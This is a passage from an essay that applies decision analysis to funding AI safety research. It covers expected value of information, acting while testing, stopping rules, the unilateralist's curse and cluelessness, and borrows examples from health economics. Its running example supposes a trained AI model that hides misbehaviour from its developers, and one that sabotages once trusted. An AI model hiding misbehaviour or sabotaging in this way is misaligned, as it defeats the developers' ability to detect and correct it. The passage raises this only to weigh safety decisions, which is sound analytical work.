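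Learning how well the Course House prevents crime was worth €125 million, learning the same about family therapy €91 million, and learning the true cost of the Course House €28 million. These add up to €244 million, well above the total, for the same reason that the funder's 1 and 6 did not add up to 7. Research into most of the other inputs was worth nothing.

EVPI reached a local peak of €127 million when a year without crime was valued at €39,000, the point at which the two programmes were equally good. It was higher still at €71,700 because each mistake cost more, even though the choice was clearer. The result therefore depends heavily on that value, which Eeren and colleagues offered only as an illustration. They took a simple average over 14 kinds of crime, so vandalism counts as much as murder. They also valued preventing a murder at $140,000, less than half the figure for a rape and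 a tiny fraction of the $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. The €176 million figure illustrates the calculation but would be a poor guide to a research budget.

### Uses in AI safety

Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt applied similar reasoning to the choice of AI safety work. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, records a recommended grant of $119,670 for the project. The Future of Life Institute's page *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes his plan to model how much good extra resources would do in different scenarios. Theoretical work and training new researchers would be better if human-level AI was far off, and direct work on safety problems if it was close.

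An uncertainty is *decision-relevant* if resolving it would change what you do. Cotton-Barratt's talk slides, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, give the example of whether advanced AI is 5 or 50 years away. Suppose both are equally likely, and a theoretical project does 2 units of good if AI is 5 years away and 10 if it is 50 years away, while a practical project does 8 and 4. Each project averages 6 units, but a funder who knew the date could always pick the better one and average 9, so knowing the date is worth 3 units. If the practical project did 8 and 11 units instead, it would be better in both cases, and the funder could ignore the argument about dates.

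The slides also cover which facts about the future people should try to change. A good target matters to the outcome, and people can affect it and know which direction is better. Cotton-Barratt counted the amount of well-directed safety work as a good target and the arrival date of advanced AI as a bad one. For facts that nobody is trying to change, the relative value of work aimed at two scenarios is the ratio of their probabilities times the ratio of how much good the work would do in each. If early arrival is a quarter as likely as late arrival, but work aimed at it would do six times as much good in its scenario, that work is worth 1.5 times as much as work aimed at late arrival. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, Cotton-Barratt suggested that people have more influence over near-term scenarios because they can better assess what these will look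 like.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure which questions about AI risk are most worth answering. Between May 2022 and October 2023, it interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and named earlier events that would greatly change that probability. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their probability of extinction would change if the event did or did not happen.

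The score for each question is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. For a forecaster who gives extinction a probability u, the uncertainty is:

H(u) = −u log u − (1 − u) log(1 − u)

H(u) is zero if u is 0 or 1 and largest if u is 0.5. The score is the average fall in H after learning the answer, divided by H(u). A question about an event that would greatly change u but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score.

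The best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.3 percent. McCaslin and colleagues also scored ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, and the best of these reached 0.28 percent. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But there were only eight forecasters, and they made some of their forecasts in under a minute. The popular questions were also easy to beat, since the sites had not chosen them to be informative about extinction.

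The method takes a great deal of labour, though software could do some of it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 varied forecasting questions and resolved them several months later. Its questions were for testing AI forecasters, however, and someone would still have to work out which ones bear on a given decision.

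McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it measures how much an answer would change beliefs, not how much it would improve a decision. A large change in belief can have no value for a decision. Suppose the funder of the training method puts the chance of hiding at 10 percent, and an answer to some question is equally likely to move it to 2 or 18 percent. That answer would remove about 12 percent of the funder's uncertainty, twice the share for the best question about extinction. But it is worth nothing, because both figures are below 25 percent and the funder would go ahead either way. Now suppose the chance is 24 percent and an answer is equally likely to move it to 22 or 26 percent. This removes only 0.2 percent of the uncertainty, but at 26 percent the funder would decline and avoid an average loss of 0.4 points, so the answer is worth 0.2 points.

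The extinction questions also concern the size of the danger, and someone can learn a lot about that without learning whether a particular project reduces or increases it. A funder could keep the interviews but change the final question from what would change an expert's mind about extinction to what would change their mind about whether the grant does more good than harm. The interviewer would then score each answer by the decisions it would alter.

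### What the model leaves out

EVPI is the value of resolving the uncertainties in the model, so it does not cover anything the analyst has left out or treated as certain. Jackson and colleagues say in their 2021 guide that the analyst has to express every source of uncertainty as a probability distribution on the model's inputs.

Suppose the funder overlooks hidden misbehaviour and models only the size of the benefit, which is 5 or 15 points. Both values favour the grant, so EVPI is zero. Adding a 20 percent chance of hidden misbehaviour raises EVPI to 6 points. A low EVPI can therefore mean either that the decision is safe or that the model omits the main reason it might not be. EVPI caps the value of research only if the model includes everything the research could reveal.

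The published studies have gaps of this sort. The delinquency model ignored the seriousness of the crimes and the higher death rate among young offenders. The aneurysm model left out kidney damage and spinal injury after surgery. An analyst who knows about such a gap can add an uncertain input for it, or build two versions of the model and give each a probability, but neither method works for gaps that nobody has noticed.

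Before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a doctor might have assumed that suppressing extra heartbeats would save between 5 and 20 lives per thousand patients. If the drugs were cheap, every value in that range would favour prescribing them, so perfect information would have been worth nothing and a trial would have looked like a waste of money. The investigators ran one anyway and found 48 additional deaths per thousand.

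## Choosing between acting, waiting and acting while testing

While a study runs, the funder can make the grant and accept the risk, withhold the money until the results are in, or make the grant now and be ready to withdraw it. Health systems face the same choice when a treatment looks promising but has little evidence behind it.

### Four verdicts on a new treatment

A health system can adopt a treatment or reject it. It can also adopt the treatment for everyone who needs it while research continues, or pay for it only within research, so that patients get it by joining a study. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework*, worked out how NICE should choose between these four verdicts. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, turned the reasoning into a flow chart built on seven questions:

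1. Does the treatment have a positive expected net benefit?
2. Would adopting it commit large costs that nobody could recover later?
3. Does more research look worthwhile?
4. Could that research go ahead if the health system adopted the treatment, and could it go ahead otherwise?
5. Will time settle other uncertainties, such as the future price?
6. Is the research worth more than it costs?
7. Is adopting now worth more than what it gives up?

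Suppose the treatment looks good on average and adopting it doesn't commit the health system to large costs. If research is not worth its cost, the system should adopt the treatment. If research is worthwhile and can run alongside adoption, the system should adopt the treatment and continue the research.

But adoption often prevents the research. Once the health service pays for a treatment, the manufacturer has little reason to run another trial, and doctors may think it unethical to assign patients to anything else. The health service then has to weigh the benefit to current patients against the value of the evidence to future patients. If the evidence is worth more, the health service should pay for the treatment only within research, even though the treatment looks good.

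If the treatment is expected to do more harm than good, the usual choice is between rejecting it and using it only within research. But some facts, such as rare side effects, may be discoverable only when many people use a treatment. If that evidence is worth more than the expected loss in the meantime, the health system should adopt the treatment anyway and study it.

Irrecoverable costs are a reason to wait. A hospital that buys a machine meant to last ten years and abandons it after three has wasted most of the money. A treatment can also have high initial costs that later health gains offset only slowly. Patients with chronic illnesses can often wait for better evidence before starting such a treatment, unlike patients with acute illnesses. Where waiting is possible, Claxton and colleagues conclude that the health system may do better to use a promising treatment only within research,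 even if research could run alongside adoption. It may even be better to reject the treatment for now if a price change or a rival product could soon alter the decision. A lower price makes adoption more attractive, but a treatment that might be harmful can be a bad choice even if it is free.

### The funding decision over ten years

The training method from earlier is worth 10 points if it works and −30 if the model is hiding its misbehaviour, which has a 20 percent chance. Suppose these effects build up evenly over ten years, so each year is worth 1 point or −3. The test that catches 80 percent of hiding models, with 10 percent false alarms, takes two years. If its results were available at once, the funder could expect 6 points over the ten years. Leaving aside the cost of the test, the three choices are worth:

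commit now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.0
wait for the test: 8/10 × 6 = 4.8
act while testing: 2/10 × 2 + 4.8 = 5.2

Acting while testing is better than waiting by 0.4 points, which is what the method is worth on average in its first two years. This assumes that the funder can stop for nothing. In practice it may have to pay off staff, and the developer may have to rebuild safeguards that it dropped when the training seemed to work. The test raises an alarm 24 percent of the time, so a stopping cost of c points takes 0.24c off the average. Waiting is better if:

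0.24c > 0.4
c > 1.7 (approximately)

That is low compared with the 30 points at stake. A funder that has already made the grant no longer has the option of waiting, but it should still run the test and stop after an alarm, as long as stopping loses less than about 13.3 points. If stopping would lose more than that, carrying on is better even after an alarm.

The best choice also depends on how likely the funder thinks hiding is. Suppose running the test subtracts 1 point and stopping subtracts nothing. The middle columns of the table show each choice's value before the deduction for testing, and the last column takes it into account.

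| Chance of hiding | Commit now | Wait for the test | Act while testing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 8.2 | Commit now, without a test |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | Act while testing |
| 0.40 | −6.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Wait for the test |
| 0.90 | −26.0 | 0 | −5.2 | Decline, without a test |

These are the four verdicts. Waiting corresponds to "use only within research" because the team trains and tests models that nobody outside the study relies on. The third row also illustrates the odd exception, where acting while testing is better than declining even though the grant has a negative expected value. If the test worked only on models already in use, the funder could not wait for it, and acting while testing would be worth 0.2 points after paying for the test, slightly more than declining.

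AI methods may not last ten years. If a new kind of model will make this one obsolete in three years, committing now is worth 0.6 points and acting while testing is worth 1.0, before subtracting the cost of the test. A test that costs 1 point is then not worth the money, because its results would guide only one year of use.

The harm may also arrive unevenly. Suppose all 30 points of harm fall in the first month, perhaps because the model sabotages something important as soon as the developer trusts it. Acting while testing is then worth only about 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 for committing outright and about 4.6 for waiting. It does worse than committing outright because the alarm comes too late to prevent the harm, and a false alarm can still end a method that works. Before choosing to act while testing, a funder should ask how much of the possible harm would come before the results.

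### Publication

Publishing a finding usually removes the option of stopping. An author can correct or retract a paper, but cannot make readers forget a method or delete every copy of the code. A test that finishes two years later may show that publishing was a mistake, but too late to undo it. Acting while testing is then the same as committing, so the comparison is between 2.0 and 4.8.

In the late 1970s, for example, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that ending the secrecy was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. Whether or not they were right, they couldn't take the article back once it was published, but if they had waited, they could still have published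 it later.

This is a reason to wait only if waiting keeps the information private and the evidence will come reasonably soon. If the test takes t years, waiting is worth 0.6 × (10 − t) points, which is less than the 2.0 points from committing if t is more than about 6.7. Some findings also become less dangerous over time, as when a company fixes a flaw in its model that a finding describes. A later section discusses whether to publish research on the inner workings of models.

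### How often the evidence arrives

*Coverage with evidence development* is the usual name for schemes in which a health system pays for a treatment temporarily while somebody collects more data. They include adoption alongside research and use only within research. Even governments with formal procedures have found it hard to act while testing under these schemes.

The Netherlands ran such a scheme for expensive hospital drugs from 2006 to 2012. Manufacturers had four years to produce data on how well the drugs worked in practice and whether they were worth the money. Of the 12 drugs that reached the four-year mark, 11 needed an extension because the data were not ready, according to Versteeg, Stam and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit*.

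A stricter Dutch programme began in 2019. It pays only for patients who take part in data collection, and an independent institute analyses the results. Before a drug enters the programme, the manufacturer, doctors, patients' representatives and officials all sign an agreement that includes a plan for ending payment. Officials expected two drugs a year, but by April 2025 only six had entered or were preparing to. Four manufacturers turned down invitations, and one company said that collecting Dutch data was not worth the time and money.

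Payment for two cancer drugs that went through a special fast route became permanent after 22 months, mostly on the basis of international data. None of the other four drugs has reached its final reassessment. Payment for one of them, the muscular dystrophy drug ataluren, ended in April 2025, but only because the European authorities had withdrawn its licence for lack of effect. Another drug's manufacturer stopped making it. The Dutch exit plans therefore haven't yet been tested in the hardest case, when a drug fails its study but the manufacturer still wants to sell it.

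*Coverage with evidence development schemes for medical devices in Europe* (Federici, Reckers-Droog and colleagues, 2021) found 78 schemes in seven countries and the final decision for 24 of them. In 22 of those, the health system confirmed payment or, where the data were poor, prolonged it. Only the Netherlands had set in advance how effective a device had to be.

Those 22 decisions are weaker evidence of timidity than they seem, because officials had picked promising devices to begin with. One French programme, for instance, admitted only devices that officials already expected to improve on the alternatives. A more worrying problem is that bad data could lead to more payment, which would give a manufacturer whose device is failing little reason to hurry.

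Officials do sometimes withdraw payment. The Dutch paid conditionally for renal denervation, a procedure that damages nerves near the kidneys to lower blood pressure, from 2013 to 2016. They stopped paying in 2017 because the evidence did not show that it worked well enough. Drummond, Federici and colleagues (2022) describe this case in *Coverage with evidence development for medical devices in Europe*, but they also found that such schemes almost never had clear stopping rules and that no country had used value-of-information analysis to design a scheme. They suggest that officials may use the schemes partly to bargain over prices, as well as to gather evidence.

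Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, has run schemes of this kind since 2005. *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 approved studies of 26 treatments and services. By July 2023, 49 percent of the studies had reported results and 28 percent were complete. Some had started recently, so those without results had not necessarily failed. But 11 of the 32 completed studies had produced no research article. The paper counts publications and citations, not payment decisions, so it does not show how often Medicare stopped paying for something that did not work.

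A funder can work out how reliably it must stop after an alarm for acting while testing to be better than waiting. In the ten-year example, always stopping after an alarm adds 3.2 points to the value of the grant, raising it from 2.0 to 5.2. If the funder ignores one alarm in four, the value falls to 4.4, which is less than the 4.8 from waiting. Acting while testing is better only if the funder has more than an 87.5 percent chance of stopping after an alarm. Few of the bodies that run these schemes could honestly claim to be that reliable.

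### Is it easier to stop research than to start it?

*Option value* is the value of being able to change course later. Some people in AI safety use it to argue that research should continue even when nobody is sure it helps, because stopping a research programme is much easier than starting one. Others reply that stopping is often harder, because people who earn their living from a programme have a reason to defend it and outsiders may not know enough to overrule them.

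Both costs belong in the calculation. Suppose that if the funder waits, the team breaks up, and assembling a new one costs k points. The funder pays k only if the test raises no alarm, which happens 76 percent of the time. It pays the stopping cost, c, only if it acts now and the test does raise an alarm, which happens 24 percent of the time. Acting while testing is better if:

0.24c < 0.4 + 0.76k

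If a new team would mean losing 1 point, stopping would have to lose more than about 4.8 points for waiting to be the better choice. So continuing the research can be right even if stopping is harder than starting, provided that an alarm is fairly unlikely. If an alarm is likely, the loss from stopping matters more. The argument for continuing fails if nobody would actually stop, because then there is no real option to stop.

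Evidence from medicine mostly supports the view that stopping is hard. Claxton and colleagues report that NICE could not credibly threaten to withdraw a treatment merely because the manufacturer had not done the research it promised. Versteeg and colleagues cite a study in which Dutch attempts to stop paying for existing care were more likely to succeed when the people involved had no financial interest in continuing and when officials could soften the effect on patients. Ending a research grant should be easier in one respect, since it takes no treatment away from sick people. But the researchers have a financial interest in continuing, and they are often the only people who understand the work.

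The argument from option value also depends on the assumption that a programme's effects end when the programme does. A funder can stop paying for a line of research but cannot withdraw the papers already published, and companies may keep using a method after its inventors have stopped believing in it. If a programme's main danger is that it speeds up AI development, most of the harm may already have happened by the time anyone has the evidence to justify stopping the programme.

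### Writing a stopping rule in advance

A funder can make itself more likely to stop by deciding beforehand what would make it do so. In the ten-year example, each further year is worth 1 − 4p points on average, where p is the current chance of hiding. With y years left and a stopping cost of c, the funder should stop if:

y × (1 − 4p) < −c
p > 0.25 + c / 4y

If stopping loses 1.6 points and eight years remain, the threshold is 30 percent. If only two years remain, it is 45 percent, because the funder has less future harm to prevent. The money already spent does not appear in the formula and should not affect the decision.

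A rule that mentions only p is easy to evade, since supporters of the project can always argue that p is still low. It is safer to work out in advance which results would push p over the threshold. One alarm raises the chance of hiding from 20 to 67 percent, so the funder should stop. If the team then asks for another test, equally accurate but independent of the first, a clear result lowers the chance to 31 percent, which is still slightly above the threshold. A second clear result lowers it to 9 percent, and the funder can continue. The further tests need to work in different ways, because a model that can fool one test may also fool every repeat of it.

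The rule should also cover results that never come. A missed deadline may seem to leave p where it was, but failing projects probably miss deadlines more often than successful ones. If they are twice as likely to do so, a missed deadline raises the chance of hiding from 20 to 33 percent, which is over the threshold. A written rule for the training method might read:

The foundation will pay for the project for two years while an outside laboratory tests the trained models. If the laboratory reports an alarm, the developer will stop relying on the method until two further tests, of different designs, have been completed without an alarm. If either test raises an alarm, or if the first results have not arrived by 31 March of the second year, the grant will end. Three people with no stake in the project will decide whether the terms have been met. The foundation will set aside money now to pay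 staff for three more months if the grant ends early.

The last sentence makes stopping cheaper for the people who would otherwise fight it.

Drummond and colleagues warn that fixing decisions in advance is difficult because circumstances change. For example, a rival treatment may appear during a three-year study and make the old target irrelevant. They recommend reviewing the planned decisions periodically. For a grant, it would be sensible to allow changes to the rule only before anyone has seen the results, because afterwards people can always find a reason to treat an alarm as an exception.

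### When any one group can act for everyone

Waiting is pointless if somebody else goes ahead, and the unilateralist's curse, described earlier, makes that more likely as the number of groups grows. If each of N groups has a probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them takes it is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five groups each have a 20 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. With ten groups it is 89 percent. None of them has to be selfish or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg give the example of Australia's rabbits. Many people could have released rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to introduce what became the country's most hated pest. He imported a dozen or two in 1859 and reportedly thought that a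 few could do little harm.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one group can block a step. If five groups must all agree, and each has a 20 percent chance of mistaking a good step for a harmful one, at least one will block it 67 percent of the time. A rule that lets any objector veto a publication therefore replaces the risk of publishing something harmful with the risk of withholding something useful.

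Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose several remedies. One is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning, but this takes time, they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree afterward. Sometimes sharing the information is also dangerous.

A group that cannot talk to the others can require a higher estimate of a step's value before acting. In one of the paper's models, the true values of possible steps and the errors in the estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. A group on its own should act on any estimate above zero. If two groups could act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four could act, at least 1. This requires no coordination, but each group has to guess how many others there are, and some good projects will not happen.

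The groups can also agree to defer to a law, an institution or a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers together. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. In the five-group example, a majority vote would let a harmful step go ahead only if at least three groups made the same mistake, which reduces the chance from 67 percent to about 6 percent. The vote would also stop about 6 percent of good steps, almost all of which would have gone ahead if each group had acted alone.

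A vote among the groups able to publish a dangerous result favours people who are enthusiastic about the research, because it leaves out everyone who thought the work too risky to start. Including everyone the result might affect would be fairer but much harder to arrange.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the unilateralist's curse depends on each group acting on its own impression alone. A more careful group would take the others' inaction as evidence that the intervention may be harmful. But if every group holds back for this reason, their inaction is no longer evidence of anything. Groups can avoid this by acting on a favourable impression only some of the time. With 15 groups whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time, and a possible benefit as large as the possible harm, each should act on a favourable impression about 15 percent of the time.

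This only partly solves the problem. With those figures, a harmful paper gets published 99 percent of the time if the groups follow their impressions and about 43 percent of the time if they reason carefully. A majority vote would cut that to about 2 percent, so groups that can talk to one another should do so, however well they reason.

The most serious objection is historical. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* lists people who did great good by acting alone, such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg accept that following their principle might not have improved history, but reply that people may remember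 the successes of acting alone better than its failures. They add that other pressures may once have held people back too much, in which case the curse partly corrected for this.

The objection is weaker for an irreversible step, such as releasing a dangerous method, because one bad mistake can outweigh many modest successes. It is stronger when the others have their own reasons for staying silent, because in the theoretical model everybody wants the same thing and only their estimates differ. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, colleagues with the same access kept quiet, but some of them had taken part in what the papers revealed. An employee of an AI company who finds a hidden fault in an AI model should likewise ask why nobody else has reported it. The others' silence is a good reason to hesitate if they have looked and found the fault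 harmless, but it is very weak evidence about the fault if they are afraid of losing their jobs.

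## Allowing for factors nobody has listed

Every calculation so far assumes that the funder's list of factors is complete, but as the heart drugs showed, it may not be. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about whether a model contains the right factors and links, rather than about its numbers. Health economists have methods for handling some of it. Some philosophers think the uncertainty is too fundamental for such methods when the goal is to improve the whole future.

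### Models with the wrong structure

The structure of a model can change whether a policy appears better or worse than doing nothing. In *Using Parameter Constraints to Choose State Structures in Cost-Effectiveness Modelling*, Thom, Jackson and colleagues (2017) compared versions of a model for deciding which patients with symptoms of depression should get antidepressants. In the full version, patients move between four states: well, mild, moderate and severe. With a year of good health valued at £20,000, treating everyone above a very low symptom score was worth £223 more per patient in this version than treating nobody. In a simpler version that merges the three levels of depression into one, the same policy was worth £306 less per patient than treating nobody.

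The difference came from the costs. A mildly depressed patient costs £110 over twelve weeks with treatment and £49 without, but the merged version assigns every depressed patient the average cost, £186 with treatment and £149 without. When Thom and colleagues merged only the chances of moving between states and left the costs and health values separate, treatment was ahead again, by £225.

The full version of the model gave the treatment policy a 64 percent chance of being the best choice, and the merged version gave it 1 percent. An analyst who had built only one version would not have discovered the other answer by varying its inputs.

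The simplest precaution is to build several models and see whether they lead to the same decision. If they don't, the analyst can check the assumption that separates them. Thom and colleagues compare a full model with one that merges some of its states. They treat the merged model as a special case of the full one, where the merged states have equal costs, health values and chances of leading to each of the other states. The analyst then tests whether the data support those equalities.

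If both models remain plausible, the analyst can average them, giving each a probability. If w is the probability that the full depression model is right, treatment breaks even when:

223w − 306(1 − w) = 0
w = 306 / 529 ≈ 0.58

At a weight of 70 percent, treating is worth about £64 per patient on average, and finding out which model is right would be worth another £92. Analysts often set these weights by how well each model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity, but this is valid only when the models use the same data. A funder of alignment work will usually have to set the weights by judgement.

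Averaging models doesn't account for a factor that all of them omit. The statisticians Mark Strong and Jeremy Oakley address this by adding *discrepancy terms*. They break a model into steps and ask how far each step's result could be from the truth even if all the inputs were correct. This gap is the discrepancy term, and the analyst gives it a probability distribution. The analyst can then calculate the value of learning the gap in the same way as for any other input. That value is the most that improving that part of the model could be worth.

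The training method from earlier is worth 2 points on average if the chance of hiding is 20 percent. The funder suspects that the part of the model that describes how developers respond to good test results is crude, and gives it a discrepancy centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The part that describes running costs is much better, so its discrepancy has a standard deviation of only 1 point. By the bell-curve formula, fixing the part about developers is worth up to 3 points, and fixing the part about costs is worth less than 0.01. The funder should therefore talk to the people who approve releases rather than refine the cost estimates.

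Thom and colleagues object that discrepancy terms do not show which assumptions are more plausible and are hard to interpret in a complex model. A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to guess how big the discrepancy is. A funder who feels sure that nothing is missing will set it at zero and learn nothing from the exercise.

### A threshold for the unseen

A discrepancy centred on zero can make research worthwhile but never changes which option looks best today. Missing factors may be harmful on balance, though, so it is worth working out how likely a harmful one would have to be to change the decision.

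Let u be the chance that some unlisted factor overrides everything else and leaves the funder with a loss of 30 points. The grant breaks even when:

(1 − u) × 2 − 30u = 0
u = 2 / 32 = 0.0625

So a chance of about 6 percent is enough to cancel the expected gain of 2 points. If the chance of hiding is 5 percent instead of 20, the expected gain rises to 8 points and the threshold to 21 percent. A project that looks barely worthwhile has little margin for unexpected problems, which is a better reason for caution than a general feeling that something could go wrong.

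Unlisted factors can also be beneficial. If there is a 5 percent chance that one yields a gain of 30 points, the threshold for a harmful factor rises from 6 to nearly 11 percent. A funder who allows only for harmful factors will reject too many interventions.

A foundation could estimate both chances from its own records. Imagine that it looks back at forty grants and finds four in which something nobody had written down turned a likely gain into a serious loss, and one in which something unforeseen did a comparable amount of good. If the same rates apply to this grant, and each surprise is worth 30 points, the expected net benefit is:

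0.875 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 + 0.025 × 30 = −0.5

The foundation should decline. Five surprises are a small sample, and the records include only those that people have discovered. If the most important effects are decades away, or happen where nobody will ever look, there are no records of them.

### Cluelessness

A donor can be fairly confident that money for malaria nets does more good over the next few years than money for granting sick children's wishes. Lewis (2023) uses this comparison in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* to introduce the problem of *cluelessness*. The effects of both donations spread far into the future. Nobody can say much about these distant effects, but they are unlikely to be exactly zero and are probably larger than the effects the donor can assess.

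Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* distinguishes a harmless form of this problem from a troubling one. In the harmless form, stopping to chat with a neighbour may slightly change when people meet and which children they have, and one of those children's descendants may be a tyrant. Walking on may also lead to a tyrant, and since there is no reason to think either choice more likely to do so, one can ignore the possibility. In the troubling form, there are real reasons on both sides, and they are not symmetrical. Saving children's lives may make the population larger, or may lead parents to have fewer children, and a larger population may be good or bad for later generations. It is hard to say how much weight to give each of these possibilities.

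Someone in this position may not have one probability in mind. An *imprecise probability* represents a belief as a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. If a funder can only narrow the chance of hiding to between 0.1 and 0.4, the grant is worth anything from +6 to −6 points.

This is different from thinking that each number in the range is equally likely. A funder who thought that would average them, get 0.25, and be indifferent about the grant. Half a point of extra benefit would then be enough to favor the grant. For a funder whose belief is imprecise, the extra half point only moves the range to between +6.5 and −5.5, which still includes both gains and losses, so the funder still can't tell whether to make the grant.

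Under the *maximality rule*, one option is better than another only if it does better on average under every probability assignment in the set. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen combined this rule with the difficulty of knowing an action's indirect effects. He found the result in tension with many of the priorities proposed in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

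### DiGiovanni's argument

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, goes further and applies the worry to every choice that anyone makes for the sake of all beings everywhere. The argument has three premises:

1. *Normative.* To justify preferring one action on impartial grounds, it is not enough that the action seems good. One has to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to weigh up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
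2. *Conceptual.* If one's grasp of the consequences is coarse enough, one has no grounds for expecting that idealised self to rank either action higher, or to rank them equally.
3. *Empirical.* For any two actions, our grasp of the total consequences is that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action, including doing nothing, to any other. So the argument doesn't support people who want to stop AI safety work because they are unsure about it.

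The empirical premise relies on *unawareness*, which means not having thought of some relevant possibilities, or grasping them only in outline. People trying to improve the whole future keep finding crucial considerations, so there are probably more to come. They also tend to notice possibilities that interest them, so the ones they know about may not be typical. Unawareness matters less for everyday choices such as eating a sandwich. People can't list everything that might happen then either, but they understand food fairly well and have eaten many sandwiches safely.

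In the causal check described earlier, a safety research programme came out as good or bad depending on v, the value of a future run by benevolent humans. DiGiovanni's two totals come from one formula:

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01v + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = 0.01v − 0.0142

At v = 2.0 this is +0.0058, and at v = 0.2 it is −0.0122. The break-even point is v = 1.42, about twice the 0.7 assigned to the AI-run future, so the dispute over this programme depends on whether benevolent humans would use the universe at least twice as well as AI systems would. DiGiovanni thinks that any v from 0.2 to 2 is defensible.

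Changing another guess can reverse the sign again. The last term gives all the remaining futures a value of zero, but DiGiovanni's range for them goes up to 1.5. At 1.5, they add 0.0135, which changes the result from −0.0122 to +0.0013.

Most analysts would average over the range. If every v from 0.2 to 2 is equally likely, the average is 1.1 and the programme comes out at −0.0032. If higher values are somewhat more likely and the average is 1.5, it comes out at +0.0008. DiGiovanni objects that nothing in the evidence favours one set of weights over the other, so the choice of weights determines whether the result is negative or positive.

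That is a fair description of this example, but the result depends mostly on how wide the ranges are. Someone with good reasons to think that v is above 1.5 would always get a positive total from this formula.

### The critics

In August 2026 the EA Forum, which hosts much of this debate, held *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), for which it had invited essays attacking the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it received 76. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, a researcher who had reached similar conclusions. They awarded $2,500 for the best essay but withheld a special prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had changed their minds much. Their decision is not strong evidence that the argument is sound, because all three already took cluelessness seriously.

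The most popular reply to the empirical premise is that unknown effects cancel out, since an action may do unforeseen good just as easily as unforeseen harm. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, concludes that one ends up "going back to looking at the things you actually can estimate." DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad on balance is no reason to think they cancel out. If somebody discovers a new way for a project to backfire, that should change their view of what else they may have missed. One commenter answered that they should then revise the estimate and carry on. DiGiovanni responded that the discovery suggests several different revisions, with no clear way to combine them.

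The assumption that unlisted effects cancel out is convincing for the neighbour and the tyrant, but much less so for a safety project, where the unlisted effects have common causes. For example, a team that wants its grant will tend to overlook harms more than benefits, so the missing factors will be negative on average.

Critics of the conceptual premise argue that best guesses are better than chance. Lewis notes that some people forecast wars and elections better than chance without a complete model of world politics, and thinks that guesses about which actions are better should also be worth something. DiGiovanni accepts this as some evidence but calls it weak, because nobody has ever checked a forecast about the total consequences of an action, and the forecaster's intuition is only one more consideration to weigh against the others. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk somewhat supports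 this doubt, because the two camps' final median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100.

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, tries to measure the problem instead. In West's model, people are unaware of consequences because they haven't had time to work out what follows from what they already know. A beginner at chess may take a pawn without noticing that the move loses the game, but would have seen this after thinking for longer. If someone's estimate of an action's value changes less and less as they keep thinking, a reversal becomes less likely. Any funder would find it useful to record these changes. But unlike a chess player, who knows all the rules, a funder may be missing facts that no amount of thinking would turn up, and the record wouldn't reveal those.

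dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, built simulated agents to test whether those that act on a best guess do better than those that treat options as incomparable. DiGiovanni objected that exploring pays off only if the agent has enough time left to use what it learns, and that nobody knows how much time we have. Simulations also need a programmer to decide what counts as doing well and which situations the agents will face. For the real question, those are exactly the things in dispute.

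A well-known objection to incomparability is that others can exploit it. Suppose a funder has a grant proposal, A+, and another version of it, A, is worth 1 point less. A third proposal, B, is incomparable with both. The funder has no reason to refuse to swap A+ for B, and later no reason to refuse to swap B for A. After these two permissible trades, which philosophers call a *money pump*, the funder has lost a point for nothing.

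DiGiovanni replies that the trap works only on someone who ignores the past when choosing. A funder who remembers giving up A+ can refuse A. This seems right, and a foundation could adopt a written rule against accepting any proposal that is clearly worse than one it has already passed up. The money pump also provides no evidence about whether A or B has better consequences, and the normative premise requires such evidence.

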